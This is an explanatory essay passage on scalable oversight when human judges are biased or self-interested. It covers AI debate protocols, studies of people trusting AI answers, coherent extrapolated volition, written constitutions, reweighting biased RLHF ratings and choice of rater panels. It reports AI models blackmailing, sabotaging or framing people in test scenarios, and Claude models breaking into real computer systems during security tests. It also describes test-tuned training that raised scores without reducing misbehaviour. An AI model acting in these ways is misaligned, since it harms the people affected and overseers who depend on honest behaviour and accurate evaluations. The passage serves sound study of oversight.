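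Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students' passages, but not more compassionate. The preference was reliable but small. Averaged over all the qualities, the typical participant preferred GPT-4's passage in only 1.4 more of the ten pairs than they preferred the student's. When participants later learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it correctly more than half the time, and many mentioned its length and word choice. GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

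Raters sometimes chose between two explanations of the same verdict. For instance, both passages about the robbery condemn it. A rater who prefers the one that mentions "personal autonomy" may just like formal prose, so the preference isn't evidence that the rater failed to recognize that the robbery was wrong.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results call for caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

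Because the questions were difficult, the raters may have lacked the expertise to judge the answers. Most people have little practice telling a good answer to a hard dilemma from a fluent one, just as they have little practice choosing between two diagnoses of a rare disease. The raters were also strangers to the people who had written to the column, so self-interest can't easily explain their choices. A shared custom could, but the experiment would not reveal it, because it measured the quality of advice only by the raters' opinions. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly to please people like them, so its win over Appiah may mean that it gives better moral advice, or only that it has learned what readers like to hear.

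## Debate and assisted judging when the judge is biased

The people who preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's had nobody to point out its flaws. Debate adds a critic by having AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*.

1. Two AIs receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
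3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most useful true things.
4. That AI wins and the other loses, so neither gains by overlooking the other's mistakes.

Suppose someone asks two AIs where to go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of the passport or known about the faster service, but can judge both points once the AIs raise them. If both AIs argue well, each raises the objection most likely to succeed, so the person can judge a single line of argument instead of every argument about Bali.

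A debate can also reduce a question that nobody could check directly to one that a person can. Suppose an AI claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. It must then say how many are in each half of the range. If its two figures add up to 80,000, at least one is wrong, and the opposing AI says which. They split that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The human judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

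The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, debate lets the evaluation assumption hold for much harder problems. A judge who can check answers quickly can settle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues show that the same kind of judge, watching a perfectly played debate, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof uses a judging algorithm chosen to suit the problem, which always gets the last step right, while developers have to rely on human judges.

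If the go-between judged a debate about the quarrel, one AI might say that no apology is due because telling the secret helped the woman. The other might reply that she had asked for silence, and the first might answer that she would never have spoken up for herself. The go-between can remember whether she asked for silence, but also has to decide whether helping her justified ignoring her wishes. That is a moral question the go-between was probably already getting wrong before the debate began.

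### Judges who start out wrong

Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They also said a skeptic could accept that debate works for judging whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, but doubt that it would persuade people to give up mistaken moral sentiments.

Their only formal experiment used a computer program as the judge. Two other programs argued about a handwritten digit that the judge couldn't see, revealing one pixel at a time. The judge recognized the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time, while the honest side won 88.9% of debates with six pixels. The remaining errors were more systematic. With random pixels the judge made many different mistakes, but most of the lies that succeeded in debate involved an 8 or a 9.

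Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers needed to study the judges as well as the machines. They expected people's answers to show both cognitive and ethical biases, such as favoring one's own group. Debates could still be unbiased if a biased judge gives way when someone points out the bias, but they could be more biased than the judge if the judge is happy to have the bias confirmed. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they didn't know which side people are on.

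Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in every role, since the AIs of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language. To score such an experiment, researchers need questions with known answers, but debate is meant to settle questions without known answers. Irving and Askell suggested a partial solution based on a study in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés under White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could test whether debate reduces the name's influence.

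In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about obscure matters of science and technology. About half began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. People who read a debate between two copies of an AI went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who heard from a single AI, assigned to argue for one answer, right or wrong, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

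The final gap between those groups is small enough to be chance, since each seems to have had fewer than 100 people. But the debate group's improvement matters if developers pool verdicts, because it raised people's accuracy above 50%, the point where majority voting starts to help. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes had more weight. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy further.

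These results are encouraging about false beliefs, but nobody had anything to lose by learning, for example, that supersonic aircraft existed. People would also have done much better by asking a commercial AI model than they did with debate. Five such models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before seeing any debate.

### Trusting the AI

Asking the AI and accepting its answer is hard to outperform, but it isn't really oversight. In an influential 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They gave some of the credit to strategies such as cross-examining the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suspect that participants did well partly because they asked the model and accepted its answers.

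Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts. On factual exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. People who sent none did best. This suggests that they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word for it. People may also have asked more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that cross-examination hurt. But a person who only fills in what the model doesn't know will contribute less as models improve, and won't catch the model's mistakes on anything else. (The pattern didn't appear in a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, where people rarely knew the answer themselves.)

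They then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Another group also read a short argument for each answer, which is roughly a debate with one turn per side. This group scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

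In the main experiment, people had more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into when checking its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

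Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Although people had good reason to trust GPT-4 at first, because it was usually right, informative research should on average have lowered their confidence in its wrong answers if they had weighed it properly. This happened partly because many of the suggested lines of research were unhelpful. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer.

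These judges made systematic errors, but they were biased rather than corrupted, since they lacked expertise and had no reason to want GPT-4 to be right about surgery. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple forms of help, not a full debate, and that expert judges might do better. Both models were old by 2026. A go-between who starts out trusting a chatbot that says no apology is due would have the same bias as these judges, as well as a personal one.

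### Letting the critic overrule the judge

If judges are going to make systematic errors, perhaps a debate can allow for them. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human as an oracle, which here just means something that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly a different one on different days. The oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. If μ is a distribution, meaning a description of how often each question comes up, the assumption is

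P(the human is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, when *x* is a question drawn from μ.

The debate then gets an extra rule.

1. One AI defends a claim, and a second AI, the critic, tries to refute it.
2. The critic chooses a way of marking questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them, as measured on μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, the critic may replace the human's answer with any other.
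4. The defender wins only if the claim still has enough support.

Suppose a false claim would win only because of the human's mistakes. Those mistakes cover at most a fraction ε of questions, so the critic can mark those questions and supply the right answers, and the claim loses. But the critic may also replace right answers with wrong ones, so a true claim wins only if it still has enough support whichever fraction ε of the answers the critic replaces.

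Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example that helps show which claims could survive. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If a defender can point to only 50 such papers, a single mistake overturns the result, but with 66 the result survives 16 mistakes. In their protocol, the critic can win just by showing that an argument depends too delicately on its parts.

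This protects against a few bad answers but not against a prejudice that affects all of them. If the judge wrongly believes that good intentions excuse everything, 66 separate arguments from good intentions will look like solid support. Li and colleagues also treat the human's answers to the final questions as correct. They prove that no protocol for this class of problems can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment is the answers people give.

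Irving's rule would be difficult to put into practice. The critic can't list every question it would mark, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate and querying the copy about each question as it comes up. Developers could test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving isn't sure how much of the guarantee would hold for real debaters.

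### Which questions to count

The rule leaves unclear whether μ covers the questions people ordinarily face or the ones trained debaters put to them. The same judge can have very different error rates on the two sets of questions.

Irving warns that a judge's low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 ordinary questions touch the judge's own interests, and that the judge gets all 200 wrong and the other 9,800 right. The error rate is 2%. If half the questions that debates reach touch the judge's interests, the same judge gets half of the debate questions wrong. Debates may well drift in this direction, because they narrow to whatever the two sides still dispute.

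Neither way of measuring ε works well here. If ε is 2% of ordinary questions, the critic may mark every question that touches the judge's interests. The critic can then correct all the judge's mistakes, but it can also overturn half the answers in the debate, so few true claims about those matters would survive. If ε is 2% of the questions that debates reach, the critic can correct only one in 25 of the judge's mistakes, and false claims can win. A developer could raise ε to 50% of the questions that debates reach, but that would bring back the first problem.

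Developers can at least observe the questions that trained debaters ask, but they may not know which questions people ordinarily face. Irving says that a low error rate is still an assumption in both cases.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone would decide what ε is. Irving had wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but Dai pointed out that many of the questions developers want people to answer have no independent source of right answers to check people's answers against.

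Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, and developers who know μ can compare ordinary judges with that team. Otherwise, they can choose ε by what works instead of by what is safe, raising it until the AI stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which has a person check a single AI's claims, bases its guarantees partly on how often the person gets a check wrong, and leaves each user to supply that figure.

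Dai raised a second objection, which Irving's reply didn't address. The questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny fraction of all questions, so a critic who knows the topic in advance might be able to mark every one of them. For example, all possible questions about the go-between, the shy friend and the secret would easily fit within 2% of the questions people face. If the critic marked them all, no claim about the quarrel could win, however good the judge was.

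Moral questions are the hardest case for Irving's first option. A team of pharmacists with plenty of time will be right about a drug dose more often than a hurried rater. But when a motive has corrupted someone's moral judgment, extra time may only help them find better excuses, and expertise doesn't remove the motive. A panel of strangers could give better answers about the go-between's quarrel, but not about a custom that the panel shares. Elders among Caesar's Germans would presumably have approved of the same raids as everyone else, so checking other people's answers against theirs would have shown no errors.

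The résumé test partly avoids this problem. Suppose a judge sees 100 résumés twice, under different names, and gives inconsistent verdicts on ten of them. If the name shouldn't matter, at least ten of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the error rate is at least 5%. But Irving's protocol requires an upper bound on the judge's error rate, and no number of these tests can establish one, because a judge who rejected every applicant would pass them all.

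The second option has its own problem with moral questions. A developer can tell that an AI has stopped making progress on software because the programs stop working. If the task is giving moral advice, "progress" may just mean that the judges like the advice.

The AI Security Institute, the British government body where Irving works, includes "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error that it wants researchers to study. *Cognitive Science*, the research agenda that lists them, assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in theory know. Without some such assumption there would be no errors to count, but the assumption doesn't provide a way to count them.

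### The judgments that debate leaves over

A year after proposing the allowance for errors, Irving and three colleagues at AISI argued that the problem extends well beyond ethics. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), considers the plan to have AIs do alignment research while people check the results. It argues that this could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs aren't trying to sabotage anything.

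Their argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as recognizing a bus in a picture, which people do reliably even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like. It is much harder to judge how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a more powerful one. Developers can't settle that by releasing the powerful model and waiting to see whether it causes a disaster.

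Someone also has to combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how AIs behave, that chance could be as high as 20%, and reviewers who share the assumption won't notice that the papers could all be misleading for the same reason.

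Science has often recovered from bad judgment. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, until experiment and Einstein's theory forced physicists to give it up. Physicists had decades to correct that mistake, but people who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe might not get the chance to correct theirs. If developers train AIs on those people's approval, the AIs' remaining mistakes will also tend to be ones those people don't notice.

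Bowkis and colleagues don't think that debate, or Leike and colleagues' related plan to have AIs help people judge, solves this problem yet. Both methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of these still call for judgment, and experts may disagree about them. The methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when the uncertainties are connected. Breaking up a question still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but it isn't yet known whether they do.

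The mistakes in this account don't depend on desire, so a disinterested reviewer could make all of them. But corrupted judges might find the parts easier to judge because, if Themistius was right, people judge general principles better than their own cases. A debate about the go-between's quarrel might depend on whether someone who means well may pass on a secret after promising to keep it. A developer could put that question to a stranger, or even to the go-between a month before the quarrel, without mentioning whose secret it was. This wouldn't help where custom has corrupted the principle itself.

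## Attempts to correct or replace the human judge

People judging a debate still use the standards they brought to it. Other proposals try to improve those standards or rely on someone else's. The oldest, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), proposes that an AI work out what people would want if they were better judges.

### What people would want on reflection

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A wouldn't really help him, and that his "volition" is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive. An extremely capable AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would then act on the wishes that mostly agreed.

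More knowledge and faster thinking would help a judge who lacks skill, but to correct a corrupt one, the AI has to consider who people wish they were. Yudkowsky gives an example that could almost have come from Calvin. Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Fred has made up this reason and actually hates Steve. But he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. The AI would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it wouldn't count the murder as part of his volition. Similarly, a go-between who prefers the excuse but wishes to be a friend who apologizes would turn out to want the frank answer.

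This works because Fred already has the better wish. A young man among Caesar's Germans might join the raids across the border, feel sorry for the people he robs, and wish he were a fearless raider. If an AI extrapolates him toward that ideal, he may lose his pity first. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as combining people's "possible reflective equilibria", states in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together. The raider can reach such a state by giving up either the raids or the pity. So reflection probably corrects a distorted impulse when the person's ideals are sound, and makes matters worse when the ideals are distorted too.

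Yudkowsky accepts that extrapolation has to start from people as they are. He considers giving more weight to the wise and kind, but somebody would have to decide who they were, and he thinks programmers who made that choice would be taking over the world by proxy. To critics who say that most people are rotten, he replies that they must be comparing people with a better standard, and since a human mind came up with that standard, an AI could find it there.

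That is a good reply to anyone who thinks human judgment is entirely corrupt, but it shows only that somebody has the better standard, not that most people would come to share it. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people would become kind on reflection, and the other 80% might vote to exclude them. He is more hopeful about hatred between groups, because opposing hatreds cancel out while goodwill toward everyone adds up. That wouldn't protect anyone left out of the calculation, such as chimpanzees, whose standing he would leave to the human majority.

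One possible safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and approves or vetoes it. But Yudkowsky points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. A Last Judge with a similar prejudice could veto an improvement.

Nobody has built such a system, so there is only indirect evidence about how it would work. Yudkowsky cites moral progress, such as the end of segregated buses, but that took protests by Black passengers as well as reflection by white ones. In the experiment with the strings of digits, people with more attention to spare excused themselves more. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered it a close call whether to pick the extrapolated volition of the model Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human, and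 leaned toward Claude. The choice matters only if different starting points lead to different results, and if they do, nobody can count on reflection to correct a bad starting point.

### Written principles for an AI to apply

In 2022 Anthropic tried Constitutional AI, in which a model judged answers by a list of written principles, and criticized and rewrote its own answers to fit them. The model's judgments replaced human ones in training it to be harmless, but people still judged which answers were helpful.

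In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its simple list of principles for Claude with a much longer document (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) tells the model to engage critically with ideas instead of giving "empty validation", and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". In one example, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have helped, but it can mention that hindsight makes things clearer and that the person's grief shows how much they cared.

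The go-between needs an adviser who follows this rule, but might vote against the rule when rating individual answers. Written principles are attractive mainly because they can avoid this problem. If Calvin was right that people state general rules more reliably than they apply them to themselves, a developer should get better guidance by asking people for the rule than by asking them to rate answers. The people who wrote this rule also weren't involved in the go-between's quarrel.

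However, someone still has to apply a rule to each case, for example by deciding whether it is empty validation to tell the go-between that the friend meant well, which may be true. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges in court, who work out the full meaning of a rule by applying it to one case after another. Anthropic also says that it generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, though it thinks rules make more sense where individual judgment may not be robust enough. The 2026 constitution therefore relies heavily on application, the part of moral thinking that Calvin considered more damaged.

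The AI applies the rule and has no friendship to protect, but it may have other reasons to bend the rule. In August 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model pursuing such a task might make the same mistake as Calvin's adulterer, who condemns adultery in general but excuses his own.

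### How far the principles carry over

A model also has to follow its principles in situations that its trainers didn't foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional situations in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, could achieve its goals through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained copies of the model on different kinds of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

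| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of the AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

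In the advice conversations, unlike in the test, a user faces the dilemma and nobody asks the AI to act. Training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times its size that closely imitated the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training on imitations of the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehavior on separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

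Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and that their methods don't replace good reinforcement learning. Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less encouraging seven months later, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly.

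These experiments provide little evidence about whether people's rules are sounder than their verdicts, because almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, both as a rule and in the particular case. In a more relevant comparison, Kutasov and colleagues got even worse results when they selected the training examples with a reward model from RLHF than when an AI checked them against a written instruction. But they attribute this to the reward model's lack of skill at recognizing good behavior in that setting.

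Written principles also can't correct an error that their writers share, and training a model on them more effectively would spread the error to more situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on which written specification they were trained on beforehand. If the Germans Caesar described, who approved of raiding, had written a constitution, a model that learned it thoroughly would have approved of raids in situations they had never considered.

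### Discounting suspicious verdicts

A developer can also keep human verdicts but give less weight to those that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a number β, which they put into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If β is large, raters nearly always choose the answer they value more. If it is zero, they choose at random, and a reward model learns nothing from them. Developers usually give every choice the same β. Horter and colleagues instead ask an AI judge for the probability *D* that a bias influenced the choice, and set

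β = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *D*))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and *k* is 10, a choice with a 10% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

When three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the right answer, the reward model will score the right answer higher only if the lone rater's β is more than three times each of the others'. With these figures, it is about 55 times as large. But if the AI judge gives the choices nearly equal probabilities of 45% and 55%, the lone rater's β is only 1.6 times as large, and the biased answer still scores higher.

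Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears. They simulated the biased choices rather than collecting them from human raters. Before this training, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Share of choices favoring the biased answer | Right answers after training, with β fixed at 1 | Right answers after training, with β adjusted |
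|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model almost never gave the right answer, even though a quarter of the choices had favored it. This is the amplification one would expect from the flattery example. A smaller fixed β didn't help. The adjusted model did better than the untrained one even when five in six choices were wrong.

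The adjustment's effect depended on how reliably the AI judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The judge also got some biases backwards, mistaking the sound answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues corrected this using 20 examples of each bias with known answers.

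A developer can easily find 20 examples when the rules of probability determine the right answer. For the go-between's quarrel, the developer would need 20 similar quarrels and a trustworthy verdict on each. Strangers could perhaps supply those verdicts, but nobody inside a society could supply them for a custom that everyone there accepts. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because they class it as a social bias, although it is probably closer to corrupted moral judgment than most of the biases they kept. An AI may also be poor at detecting self-serving choices, since the chatbots Cheng and colleagues studied endorsed people's conduct much more often than human advisers did.

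Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI risks paternalism when it decides that people really prefer something other than what they said. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. They also assume that people have true preferences which the bias hides. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no data can supply normative assumptions of this kind. The assumption seems reasonable for someone who has misjudged a probability and would welcome the correction, but less so for a go-between who has read both answers and rejected the frank one, since they may have meant that choice.

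### Choosing other judges

Disinterested raters can judge instead of the go-between. The best evidence for using them is the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in which Chatbot Arena's visitors favored agreement with bad moral claims and the Community Alignment annotators did not, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

Raters with no personal stake can still take sides, so a developer might mix people with opposing biases, much as Niebuhr wanted institutions to set one interest against another. This may help less than expected. In the studies by Uhlmann and colleagues, only liberals were inconsistent on one question and only conservatives on another, so an evenly mixed panel would have roughly halved each bias instead of canceling it.

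Raters from different traditions can correct errors peculiar to one tradition. Suppose people rate answers on a seven-point scale and everyone leans toward excuses by *b* points. Each tradition adds a lean of its own, typically of size *g*, and each rater adds a random error of typical size *s*. If the traditions' own leans are independent and average out to zero, the average rating from *n* raters, divided equally among *k* traditions, has an expected squared error of

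*b*² + *g*²/*k* + *s*²/*n*.

More raters shrink the last term and more traditions shrink the middle one, but neither affects *b*. If *b* and *g* are each half a point and *s* is one point, the typical error (the square root of the total) is 1.22 points for a single rater, 0.71 for 100 raters from one tradition, and 0.56 for 100 raters from five traditions. A million raters from 100 traditions would bring it down to 0.50, the lowest error a panel of this kind could reach.

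A developer cannot determine how large *b* is from the formula or the ratings. The developer should also ask whether the traditions on the panel are independent. Annotators from five countries, for example, may all do paid work online.

AI judges might seem independent of all human traditions. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models by how favorably GPT-4o judged their answers, and again by how often they agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on other answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on one set of questions and 0.97 on another, where 1 would mean the same order. But Liu and colleagues first had to discard more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers.

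This shows that models which write answers GPT-4o prefers also tend to choose the answers it prefers, with GPT-4o's preferences as the only standard. Liu and colleagues then combined a test based on this finding with a second test that needs no AI judge, and the combined results had a correlation of 0.94 with the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors. That is a success if the aim is to predict what visitors prefer, but the same kind of voters favored agreement with bad moral claims, so an AI that imitated them perfectly would have the same fault at lower cost.

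### Who approves the remedy

Someone has to decide how to extrapolate people's wishes, what goes into a constitution, which biases to discount and who sits on a panel. If human judgment is corrupt, those decisions may be corrupt too, and so may the choice of who checks them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, observes that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. Downes (2026) quotes a comment by Carlo Iacono, who asks what follows for people if Claude should accept human oversight because it can't verify its own values. Iacono writes, "We also cannot step outside our values to confirm they are good."

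A Christian could end this regress by appealing to grace. The secular reply is that people don't need to set aside all their values at once. If corruption affects only some of their judgments, they can use the others to choose a remedy.

Suppose a supervisor is right about 80% of disputes in which they have no stake. They must choose between two methods of rating answers, one right 70% of the time and the other 30%, without knowing which is which. If the supervisor's errors are independent of the methods' errors, the supervisor will agree with the better method on 62% of those disputes and with the worse one on 38%. After a few dozen cases, the supervisor can usually tell which method is better and use it for disputes in which they do have a stake. This works even if the supervisor is no wiser than the method and can't recognize the right answer in their own case.

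This requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time about the test cases. A supervisor who was right only 30% of the time would agree with the worse method more often (58% to 42%) and choose it with confidence. The method's accuracy must also carry over from cases without a stake to cases with one, and Lindsey's remark about alignment training is a reason not to assume that it will.

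People can improve their chances by choosing a remedy before they know whom it will favor. A month before the quarrel, the go-between might readily have agreed that a stranger should settle such disputes. Yudkowsky suggests another way. He asks what advice he would give members of al-Qaeda who were programming a powerful AI and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, since they think his values are wicked. So he looks for advice that would help even people who are badly mistaken without knowing it, and then follows it himself. This draws on people's ability to notice bias in others much more readily than in themselves.

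A shared custom is harder to correct in this way, but not always impossible. The Germans Caesar described presumably objected to robbery at home, so they had a sound judgment to start from. They might have condemned a raid if someone had described it without naming the tribes, as Nathan told David about the lamb. They would still have had to accept that robbing foreigners was like robbing neighbors. If they had replied that foreigners were different, their judgment about robbery at home would not have helped, and they would have needed to hear from the people they robbed.
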